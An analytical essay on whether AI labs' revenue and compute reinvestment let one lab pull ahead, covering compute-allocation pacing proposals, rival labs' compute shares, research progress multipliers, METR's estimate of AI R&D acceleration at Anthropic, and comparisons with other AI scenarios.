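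OpenAI's substitute, Sol, resembles Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model available to customers while the company keeps its best model internal. But OpenAI said it withheld Astra for safety, and the gap lasted weeks, whereas OpenBrain sells no major new model for more than half a year. OpenAI's decision also doesn't show that customers lost any compute, since they could use Sol on the chips that would have run Astra.

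Google announced a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, in the same week as Sol. The model was already rolling out, but Zvi didn't have access yet and blamed Google's marketing. A slow launch like this is weak evidence that a lab wants to keep a model for its researchers.

By mid-November Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2, and Zvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. Two labs selling equally capable products can't easily withhold new models the way OpenBrain does in early 2027. If either stopped releasing models for eight months, its customers could get something better from the other within weeks. Both labs may have stronger models internally, as OpenBrain does, but competition has so far pushed them to sell very good ones.

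### Requiring labs to sell more of their compute

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, suggests several ways to deliberately pace automated AI development within the United States. One option would divide compute in almost the opposite way to OpenBrain. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for this kind of pacing.

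The idea is to slow research while letting the company earn money from its existing models. The safety research has to be public because a regulator would find it very hard to tell safety work from work that makes models more capable. If a company used its public share for capabilities research, it would pay for all of the work and its competitors would get the results. AI Futures Project would start that share at about 5% and raise it once auditors were satisfied with the results. But if a company had to publish everything, it might avoid using its best methods in safety experiments so that others couldn't copy them.

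Companies could get around the 70% minimum by selling to a customer who was really working for them. The customer would use the model to generate training data and send it back. To prevent this, AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. The ban would stop at least the part of the flywheel Morningstar describes that depends on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check that the chips were really serving customers.

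A 70% minimum would also make it hard to earn much from each chip. In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain would have 10.5 million H100-equivalents to sell, over five times as many as in the scenario. At $78,000 each, they would earn about $820 billion a year, more than the US wage bill for customer service, software engineering and research. Prices would have to fall a long way to find that many customers, and even further if every lab was selling 70% at once. Customers would get cheap agents, but the labs' total revenue could go up or down. If it fell, investors could be less willing to pay for new chips, which would be a second way for the proposal to slow AI.

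AI Futures Project points out that any fixed percentage has a weakness, because it gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak and less later, when the group thinks time matters most. A reader of the group's blog raised a legal objection to its claim that the government could already require such measures. Agencies have only the powers that a statute gives them, and the reader argued that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. Congress would take longer to pass a new statute than the group thinks is available.

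Companies could start to disclose how they divide their compute without waiting for Congress. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that they report the division regularly and let independent auditors check it. He argues that almost every plan for slowing AI needs this, even plans that don't mention compute. For example, a company banned from starting a large training run without approval could run it on chips that the auditors don't know about. The auditors therefore need to account for all the company's chips and confirm that they are used as reported. Lifland prefers limiting research compute to only delaying training runs, because researchers would keep finding better methods during a delay. The company could then make a sudden leap when it was allowed to train, or someone could steal the methods in the meantime.

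A week later, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) combined disclosure with a cap on research compute. They illustrated this combination by showing one company before and after the change.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results reused in training | 2% | 1% |
| Research and training that make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
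| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

(The 1% is the difference between the 20% that the authors give for all capability work and the 19% for research and training.)

The first column is an example and doesn't describe a particular lab. Dean previously had the leader using 28% of its compute for customers in 2026, so his choice of about 21% for the example is still informative. If Anthropic had used 21% of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026, serving them would have cost only about 12% of its revenue.

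Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of all compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to put a more lasting policy in place. Their estimate also suggests how much a lab's progress depends on research compute, since going from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capability work by about three quarters. The smaller cut in the late 2027 example would cause a much shorter delay, broadly in line with the two months estimated above.

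Under the longer version of the proposal, on its own website (Dean and Larsen 2026), a company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours and the person or program responsible. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, because an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. About every two weeks, it would publish a report with the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not making models more capable. At first the report could be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. Dean and Larsen want to move it later into financial disclosures, where false statements carry real penalties.

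Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that appeared to meet a 15% cap could actually be using 21% for research, which is 40% more than the rule allows. The error would matter much less for checking whether a real lab's split looked like OpenBrain's, since the difference between 13% and 46% for customers is far greater.

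Other writers want to limit research compute more directly or leave companies more choice. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on each company's internal research compute and sees significant downsides to taxes on AI output, bans on new data centers and six-month training pauses. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated research becomes dangerous, after which the government would give companies incentives to move resources into safety and into spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, so for now they recommend only preparations that would be worthwhile either way.

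Another option is to restrict companies' internal use of new models and leave the division of compute alone. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has argued for blocking companies from using new models internally, and the AI Futures Project had suggested in August that they do AI research only with models at least nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a compute cap as about as good as the delay, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay has more effect later, once new models contribute a lot to research. The delay would also reverse the order in which OpenBrain uses its models, since customers could buy Agent-3 as soon as it was ready while OpenBrain's own researchers had to wait.

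## What puts the leader ahead of its rivals

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can withhold its best models only because no rival sells anything as good. It has more compute than the other labs, its AI systems speed up its research more than theirs do (a higher research progress multiplier), and it is already three to nine months ahead. Sales can help pay for the compute but contribute much less to the other two advantages. How far revenue explains the lead therefore depends on how much of the lead comes from compute.

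### How much compute the rivals have

Dean estimates each developer's share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and projects it to the end of 2027, assuming that OpenAI is the leader. The figures for Google, Meta and China include only chips used to develop advanced AI, not those that do other work, such as recommending videos.

| | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | OpenAI's compute ÷ theirs, 2024 | OpenAI's compute ÷ theirs, 2027 |
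|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | – | – |
| Google | 6% | 16% | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| China | 2–3% | 12% | 1.7–2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Meta | 4% | 6% | 1.25 | 3.3 |

(The last two columns are calculations added here.)

OpenAI starts slightly behind Google and ends slightly ahead. It gains on Anthropic and Meta, loses ground to xAI, and at best keeps its lead over China. Dean expects China's separate companies to move towards a single national effort.

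Dean's estimate that xAI uses 12% of the world's compute is probably too high. He writes that xAI uses all the compute it owns, but he lists it as owning only 9%. The owners' shares add up to exactly 100% with xAI at 9%, so 9% looks right. OpenAI would then have 2.2 times as much compute as xAI.

Small changes to Dean's assumptions would remove OpenAI's lead over Google. If OpenAI had 15% of the world's compute, the bottom of Dean's range for the leading company, it would have less than Google. Dean also expects the share of compute that Google owns to fall from 21% to 18%, and expects Google to use 90% of what it owns for AI development. If Google kept its 21% and used 90% of it this way, it would have 19%, practically the same as OpenAI.

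But that 90% is a strong assumption, because Dean thinks Google was using only about 30% of its AI chips this way in 2024. If Google reached 60%, it would have about 11% of the world's compute for AI development, and OpenAI would have nearly twice as much. So the size of the leader's advantage depends at least as much on how Google uses its chips as on how many agents OpenAI sells.

### What extra compute is worth in months

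Comparing compute with a head start requires converting it into time. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, another supplement to *AI 2027*, guess that a frontier lab with a tenth of its compute would still do research at 40% of its current speed. If every tenfold change has the same effect, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.4. OpenAI's advantage over Google then gives:

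1.25^0.4 ≈ 1.09

OpenAI's research would run 9% faster than Google's, which would put it about one month further ahead after a year.

The 40% is based on very little evidence. Six AI safety researchers answered a poll on Slack, and their median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought frontier research needs more compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median researcher expected ten times as much compute to speed up their work by a factor between 1.2 and 2. Using that range instead reduces OpenAI's 9% to between 2% and 7%.

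More compute also allows bigger training runs. In Dean's forecast the leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, so Google at the end of 2027 has as much as OpenAI had about two months earlier. Together, the two effects put OpenAI roughly three months ahead of Google after a year. The same method puts it about eight months ahead of Anthropic, but its lead is the gap to its nearest rival, Google.

Even those two months matter less during a takeoff. In *AI 2027*, compute and algorithms contribute about equally to normal progress, so two months of compute growth adds about as much progress as two months of ordinary algorithmic research. A lab with a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain's level in the third quarter of 2027, does that much research in little more than a day.

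Compute matters far more if OpenBrain has much less of it than its rivals. If weak sales left OpenBrain with 5% of the world's compute while Google had 16%, OpenBrain's research would run at about 63% of Google's speed, and it would lose a three-month lead in about eight months. Revenue can therefore protect a head start by paying for enough compute to keep up, even when it can't pay for enough to create a lead.

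### How the multiplier widens a head start

Dean gives the leader an average multiplier for each quarter of 2027. A rival that follows the same path gets the same multipliers a few months later.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 4x | 10x | 50x | 2,000x |
| Rival three months behind | Below 4x | 4x | 10x | 50x |
| Rival nine months behind | Below 4x | Below 4x | Below 4x | 4x |
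| OpenBrain's speed ÷ nearest rival's | – | 2.5 | 5 | 40 |

(The rows for the rivals are an illustration added here.)

In the final quarter, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 40 times as fast as those of a company three months behind, while its extra compute gives it a 9% advantage.

The rival is still only three months behind, though. A lab's multiplier comes from its AI systems, so the rival gets a similar one when it builds similar systems. But the amount of progress made in three months grows. OpenBrain's progress in the three months to the end of March 2027 equals a year of research without AI help. In the three months to the end of September, it equals twelve and a half years. A three-month lead is enough for the story if it can decide which lab has a superhuman AI system first and what that lab does with it.

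OpenBrain's lead comes mainly from its head start, which is decisive because the multiplier is steep. If OpenBrain had no head start, Google would get nearly the same multipliers at nearly the same time. A steep multiplier is also necessary, since otherwise OpenBrain would be a few months ahead in an ordinary race, as several real labs have been. Removing OpenBrain's extra compute would not change the scenario much.

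*Takeoff Forecast* supports this reading. It starts in March 2027 with a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is that superintelligence follows about a year later, assuming no increase in training compute. The progress comes from better algorithms, so the leader doesn't need to buy more chips with its 2027 sales to reach superintelligence.

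The leader does need a lot of chips to begin with. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that OpenBrain has about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and can run 200,000 automated researchers on 5% of them. A rival with the same AI and four fifths of the compute could run 160,000 on the same share, which doesn't seem like a decisive handicap.

The forecast follows a single project, so it doesn't explain why one company should reach the superhuman coder months before the rest. It also shows how easily a head start could be lost. It gives a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is a scientific problem that would take people 2 to 15 years to solve. At the multiplier of 5 expected from a superhuman coder, 15 years of research would take three years, or somewhat less if the multiplier rises along the way. A company nine months behind would then reach the same problem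 long before OpenBrain solved it.

Even a moderate delay helps the followers. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for that step is 0.3 years, while the combined median of four FutureSearch forecasters is 0.55 years. For the next step, to an AI vastly better than any human researcher, the medians are 0.3 years and 1 year, respectively. On FutureSearch's figures, a company nine months behind would have its own superhuman coder well before the leader finished the second step. According to a disclaimer added in December 2025, the project's forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

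### Two companies that reinvest the same fraction

The argument that sales create a lead is strongest when neither company has another source of money. Suppose the leader earns $40 billion a year from AI and its rival earns $20 billion. Each spends half of its AI revenue on renting compute and uses compute worth 20% of that revenue to serve customers.

| | Leader | Rival with AI sales only | Rival with $10B of other profits |
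|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $40B | $20B | $20B |
| Compute paid for by AI revenue | $20B | $10B | $10B |
| Compute paid for by other profits | – | – | $10B |
| Total compute | $20B | $10B | $20B |
| Used to serve customers | $8B | $4B | $4B |
| Left for research and training | $12B | $6B | $16B |

In the first two columns, the leader has twice as much research compute as its rival, which makes its research 32% faster by the formula above. The rival falls about three months further behind every year. The compute ratio stays at two to one unless the extra research also brings the leader a growing share of the customers.

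In the third column, the rival spends $10 billion a year of profits from another business, such as advertising. This gives it as much total compute as the leader, but a third more for research, because it doesn't have to serve AI customers to earn the extra money. Its research is about 12% faster than the leader's. An extra $6 billion a year would have been enough to match the leader's research compute.

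Google's parent, Alphabet, is the obvious company in that position. According to Dean, Google had announced $75 billion of spending for 2025, and he expected $44 billion of it to go to AI servers. The $44 billion is about three times what he expected the leading AI company to earn that year, $14 billion.

The two figures aren't directly comparable because Google buys its servers and keeps them for several years, while the leading lab mostly rents. If Google used all its servers from 2025 to develop AI, they would supply about $9 billion of compute a year at *AI 2027*'s ratio of $1 of yearly rent for $5 of hardware, close to the $10 billion in the example. If it used 30% of them, they would supply less than $3 billion.

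Google also gets more computing power for its money. It designs its own AI chips, and Dean estimates that it paid $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024, while Microsoft paid $39,000. He expected the gap to narrow in 2025, with Google paying $20,000 and Microsoft $23,000.

To keep up and own 18% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, Alphabet would still have to add about 14 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2027. At Dean's prices of $15,000 to $20,000 each, they would cost $210 billion to $280 billion. So Dean assumes that Alphabet will spend this much whether or not its AI products sell well. If it didn't, the leader's compute advantage would be much larger than 1.25.

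Alphabet also helps pay for a rival's compute through its stake in Anthropic. A scenario with separate, self-funding labs leaves out this kind of connection.

### Changes of leader since 2024

OpenAI lost its lead in revenue, which shouldn't happen if leads compound. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized sales were $68 billion, while OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion in July.

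Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about a year if it started with a third of OpenAI's revenue, which fits what happened.

Anthropic could do this partly because it reinvested a larger fraction of its revenue. In 2025 it spent 1.6 times its revenue on compute, with investors covering the difference. Dean had attributed Anthropic's smaller share of compute at the end of 2024 to lower revenue, fewer users and, as a result, poorer access to capital. That explanation was reasonable for 2024, but investors funded Anthropic well beyond its sales before it overtook its larger rival.

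The lead in capability also changed hands. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by the blogger nostalgebraist, tracks each lab's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index over time. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It overtook the other labs and stayed ahead for a while. The rate at which Anthropic's scores rose also roughly doubled in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. By mid-November 2026 the two companies' best released models were level again.

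The AI Futures Project can accommodate this by saying that OpenBrain is whichever company leads, but a change of company still affects the explanation of the lead. A lab that took the lead in 2026 can't owe it to an advantage that had been compounding since 2024, because another company held that advantage for most of that time. Attributing the leader's compute to a different company isn't enough either, since Dean projects that OpenAI's share will grow to 20% and Anthropic's to 11%.

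These changes are weaker evidence about 2027 because, in the scenario, the multiplier becomes large only after AI does most of the research. A lab that reached that point first might keep its lead even though earlier leaders lost theirs. That depends on whether any lab's research is speeding up much more than its rivals'.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on what puts the leader ahead is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies for its work. METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

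METR's work took eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark results, including results for unreleased Anthropic models.

METR based its central measurement on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

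METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up in AI progress. It guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, although it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

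Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions partly by arguing that publishing the causes of its acceleration "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed comes from methods that rivals could copy, and its advantage would last only as long as it kept them secret.

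METR says in its summary that the estimate could be too low if growth has sped up again very recently, or if AECI captures only some of the models' growing effect in the world. The estimate could also be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration were lower than METR's 1.9 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 times in a later one for a Haiku model. Some of the difference is because METR's figure includes newer internal models. METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report and judged that it understated the acceleration.

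The difference matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models. One of the policy's thresholds is met when progress is twice as fast as the highest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In September, Anthropic's figure fell short of a sustained doubling. By early November, Anthropic had written in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) quotes this phrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

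### Converting METR's figure into a multiplier

METR's "twice as fast" refers to overall progress, so it isn't equivalent to a research progress multiplier of 2. The multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithmic progress and compares research with and without AI help.

A rough conversion uses the scenario's assumption that algorithms supply half of normal progress. If yearly progress used to be 1, algorithms and compute each contributed 0.5. If the total then doubled to 2 while compute still contributed 0.5, algorithms contributed 1.5, three times as much as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase and other improvements in algorithms caused the rest, algorithms would have contributed 0.7 without AI. AI's multiplier on algorithmic progress is then 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.1.

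Cotra also arrives at two to three times for algorithms, then estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. If research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labor speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the necessary speed-up today at perhaps ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

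That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The agreement is only weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its framing and small sample, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

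Kwa (2026) avoids self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa also works at METR, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

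A multiplier between 2 and 3 is near the path in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and Dean's average for the first quarter of 2027 is 4. thezvi thinks Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. That is possible, but METR's range is too wide to confirm it or rule it out. If AI caused the whole increase, overall progress at 1.3 times the old rate would mean a multiplier of 1.6, and progress at 3 times the old rate would mean a multiplier of 5. Anthropic could therefore be at the stage OpenBrain reaches in early 2026 or the one it reaches in March 2027, when it gets its superhuman coder.

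Still, a multiplier of 2 or more before coding is fully automated is some evidence for the scenario. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had smaller speed-ups at this stage than the group's earlier model, which was one reason the group then expected coding to be automated three to five years later than it had before.

### Whether rivals have sped up too

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show that Anthropic is speeding up more than OpenAI or Google. When METR included models from all developers, the increase since October 2025 was 1.4 times instead of 1.9, a difference that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

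nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic caught up with something OpenAI had already done. Each lab's slope roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Large-scale training of reasoning models seemed to explain it, and nostalgebraist asks why the same cause, arriving later, shouldn't explain Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits the first half of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and credited reasoning models.

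This would also explain METR's worry about the starting point. If Anthropic started large-scale reasoning training late, its progress before October 2025 was slower than that of OpenAI, its main rival, and a return to OpenAI's pace would look like a doubling.

METR agrees that causes other than AI help mattered in late 2025. The disagreement is about why Anthropic is still improving so fast a year later. As far as nostalgebraist can tell from sparse data, Anthropic's scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the change, whereas help from steadily better AI might be expected to make them rise faster and faster. Cotra's argument about diminishing returns may explain this, because researchers may need more and more AI help just to keep up the new pace. But to produce a straight line, the growing help would have to offset the growing difficulty fairly closely. METR may have seen evidence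 that settles this, since its reasons for the 80% are redacted.

If reasoning training caused the speed-up, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI's pace and has no lasting advantage from it. If AI help caused it, the lab with the best internal models could pull away, as OpenBrain does. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, so the labs may not be tied even if their released products are. Comparing the labs would require both companies' internal scores on the same tests for the same months.

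## How other scenarios treat revenue and reinvestment

OpenBrain's sales help pay for its chips, and its head start matters because AI then takes over the research. Other writers combine these elements differently, so comparing their scenarios can show which ones a story of fast AI progress needs.

The six scenarios compared here have different purposes. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) describes the most realistic path he could write, year by year from 2022 to 2026. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, extends trend lines to superintelligence. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), by the blogger L Rudolf L, explores where current trends might lead. CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is a stress test for investors, written as a memo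 from June 2028. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. *Europe 2031* (2026) follows Europe's position in AI along a default course, with an epilogue in which Europe does better.

| Scenario | What companies sell | Revenue | Who pays for compute | Does one company pull ahead? | What slows the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
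| *What 2026 looks like* | Chatbots, then assistants in 2026 | No yearly totals; sales repay training costs in about a year | Customers and investors | No | Chip shortages, and products that disappoint in 2024 |
| *Situational Awareness* | AI add-ons for office workers, then AI workers | $100B run rate at one company by mid-2026 | Big technology companies, from profits and borrowing | The US lead over China matters more | Electricity, chips and the size of the economy |
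| *A History of the Future* | Software and, at first, unreliable agents | – | – | No, several labs compete | Costly experiments, and work that more intelligence doesn't speed up |
| Citrini | Agents that replace office staff | No total; a typical company's AI budget rises from $5M to $20M | Customers, out of saved pay | No | Nothing, unless governments act |
| *Plan A* | – | No figure in the announcement | – | Published research makes a lead harder to keep | A US–China agreement |
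| *Europe 2031* | – | No figure in the compute forecast | – | Compares regions instead of companies | Output of chipmaking machines |

(A dash means there is nothing to compare.)

### Selling to people who keep their jobs

In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the chatbot market is modest, and people in 2022 pay for chatbots mainly because they are fun. The day after posting, he added a note putting China's chatbot market at $420 million a year with 10 million active users, or $42 per user. The note cites an estimate of about $2 billion for the world market, growing by around 30% a year. At that rate, the market would reach $7.4 billion in 2026, about a fifth of OpenBrain's revenue alone that year in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo predicted faster growth but didn't say how much faster.

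In the story, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train by 2023, and sales repay that within a year or so. Then growth slows, because the people who enjoy chatbots already have them and most of the new apps don't work. Assistants that do serious, lucrative work arrive only in 2026, when the stock market "is going crazy about them". The effect on world economic growth is still too small to notice.

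Aschenbrenner expected much more revenue. OpenAI's run rate had reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. He supposed that it would reach $10 billion in early 2025 and keep doubling every six months, which would bring a company such as Google or Microsoft to a $100 billion run rate from AI by mid-2026. At that pace, tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, so a company at $10 billion in January 2025 would reach $100 billion in September 2026, slightly later than he estimated.

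He also rebuilt the figure from customer numbers and prices. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paying subscribers, and if a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, that would bring in $140 billion a year. The add-on could use much less capable technology than the agents in FutureSearch's forecast, because it only has to save a worker a few hours a month. But it needs 117 million customers at $100, while FutureSearch's ChatGPT line needed 60 million at $20.

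Microsoft would have an advantage in finding these customers because it already bills them every month. OpenBrain has no such customer base in *AI 2027*. If Aschenbrenner's route is right, the company with the best distribution could earn the most from AI, and it might buy its model from another company.

### Paying for AI out of payroll

In Citrini's memo, companies buy AI to cut costs, and they keep buying as the economy shrinks. The loop has five steps:

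1. AI agents get better and cheaper, and companies lay off office staff.
2. The companies spend part of the saved pay on more AI.
3. People who have lost their jobs or taken worse ones spend less. Those still employed save more, because they expect to be next.
4. Businesses that sell to consumers lose sales, so they lay off staff and buy AI to protect their margins.
5. AI suppliers take in more money, AI improves, and the next round of layoffs begins.

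CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so a weak economy gives it a reason to buy more AI. If about 4,200 companies did the same, their added AI spending would equal the $62.6 billion of agent sales in FutureSearch's forecast, and they would cut $125 billion of pay.

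The AI in this example costs half as much as the pay it replaces. Elsewhere in the memo, though, a Claude agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. At those rates, the company could replace $30 million of payroll for $400,000 a year, so it's hard to see why it would spend $15 million. It might run dozens of agents for each person who left, or buy much more expensive ones. But Citrini needs cheap agents to explain the layoffs and expensive ones to explain why Nvidia's revenue keeps setting records and why cloud companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers.

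Payroll savings can also fund only limited growth. Suppose the company in the example repeatedly cuts its remaining payroll by 30% and spends half of each saving on AI. Its AI budget rises from $5 million to $20 million, then $30.5 million, then about $38 million, and can never pass $55 million. The budget is multiplied by 4 in the first round, about 1.5 in the second and about 1.2 in the third. AI suppliers' total revenue could keep tripling for a while as more companies start cutting payroll, but only until most have started.

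Some of the disruption in the memo earns the labs nothing. A purchasing manager gets a 30% discount from a software supplier by threatening to replace it with tools built by OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI doesn't make a sale. By March 2027, the median American uses 400,000 tokens a day, ten times as many as at the end of 2026. But because smaller models now run on phones and laptops, usage can grow much faster than the labs' income.

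In the memo, the companies most threatened by AI become the most eager to buy it. Its fictional account of ServiceNow, a real company that sells workflow software by the seat, has customers cutting 15% of their staff and canceling 15% of their licenses. ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own workforce and spends the savings on AI. This is a plausible reason for fast adoption, and *AI 2027* has no equivalent. No lab pulls ahead as a result, though. The agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and an open-source model from China, and Citrini doesn't say how sales are divided among them.

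### Where the saved pay goes

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days, arguing that the essay showed ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The main economic objection is that the pay a company saves becomes someone else's income. When the company in Citrini's example cuts $30 million of pay, $15 million goes to its AI supplier. The other $15 million goes to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices. Total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers did.

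Suppose the workers had been spending 90% of their pay, or $27 million. The AI supplier spends its whole $15 million on chips, electricity, buildings and staff. If the rest becomes profit and shareholders spend 30% of it, that adds $4.5 million. Spending falls by $7.5 million, a little over a quarter of what the workers' losses alone would suggest. If competitors force the company to pass on its savings as lower prices, and customers spend 90% of what they save, spending rises slightly, to $28.5 million. (The percentages are invented for illustration, and the example leaves out taxes, unemployment benefits and any new jobs the workers find.)

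Citrini uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, and remarks that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. But if a company sells what its agents produce, somebody receives the money, and the people who own and supply the machines do spend.

The objection doesn't rule out a recession. Shareholders may save most of their gains, and American companies may buy chips from Taiwan, which supports jobs there. Citrini points out that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and assumes that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Data center profits don't help a laid-off product manager pay her mortgage, so the memo's account of how losses spread through $13 trillion of mortgages could hold even if total income didn't fall.

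Governments and central banks could also respond. Citrini is right that cutting interest rates wouldn't make human work valuable again, but lower rates and direct payments could still support total spending. In the memo, lawmakers consider funding payments to displaced workers partly through a tax on AI inference (running models for users). Such a tax would also take money out of the reinvestment loop, unless the labs could pass all of it on to customers.

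The claim that the loop has "no natural brake" is doubtful even without government action. If every company wants more AI at once and chip production can't keep up, the price of running agents rises until some staff are cheaper to keep. A shortage of finance would be another brake. In the memo, US share prices have fallen 38% from their peak by June 2028, yet spending on data centers holds up because customers are saving money. A fall that large would probably cost real labs some of the outside money they rely on.

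*A History of the Future* has a premise about jobs similar to Citrini's, with most competent organizations no longer hiring technical staff from around 2028. But its economy grows by about 5% a year, while Citrini's collapses. So how much AI replaces workers doesn't determine what happens to the wider economy, and anyone who forecasts revenue on the assumption of a great deal of replacement needs to explain where the customers' own customers will get their income.

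### From sales to very large clusters

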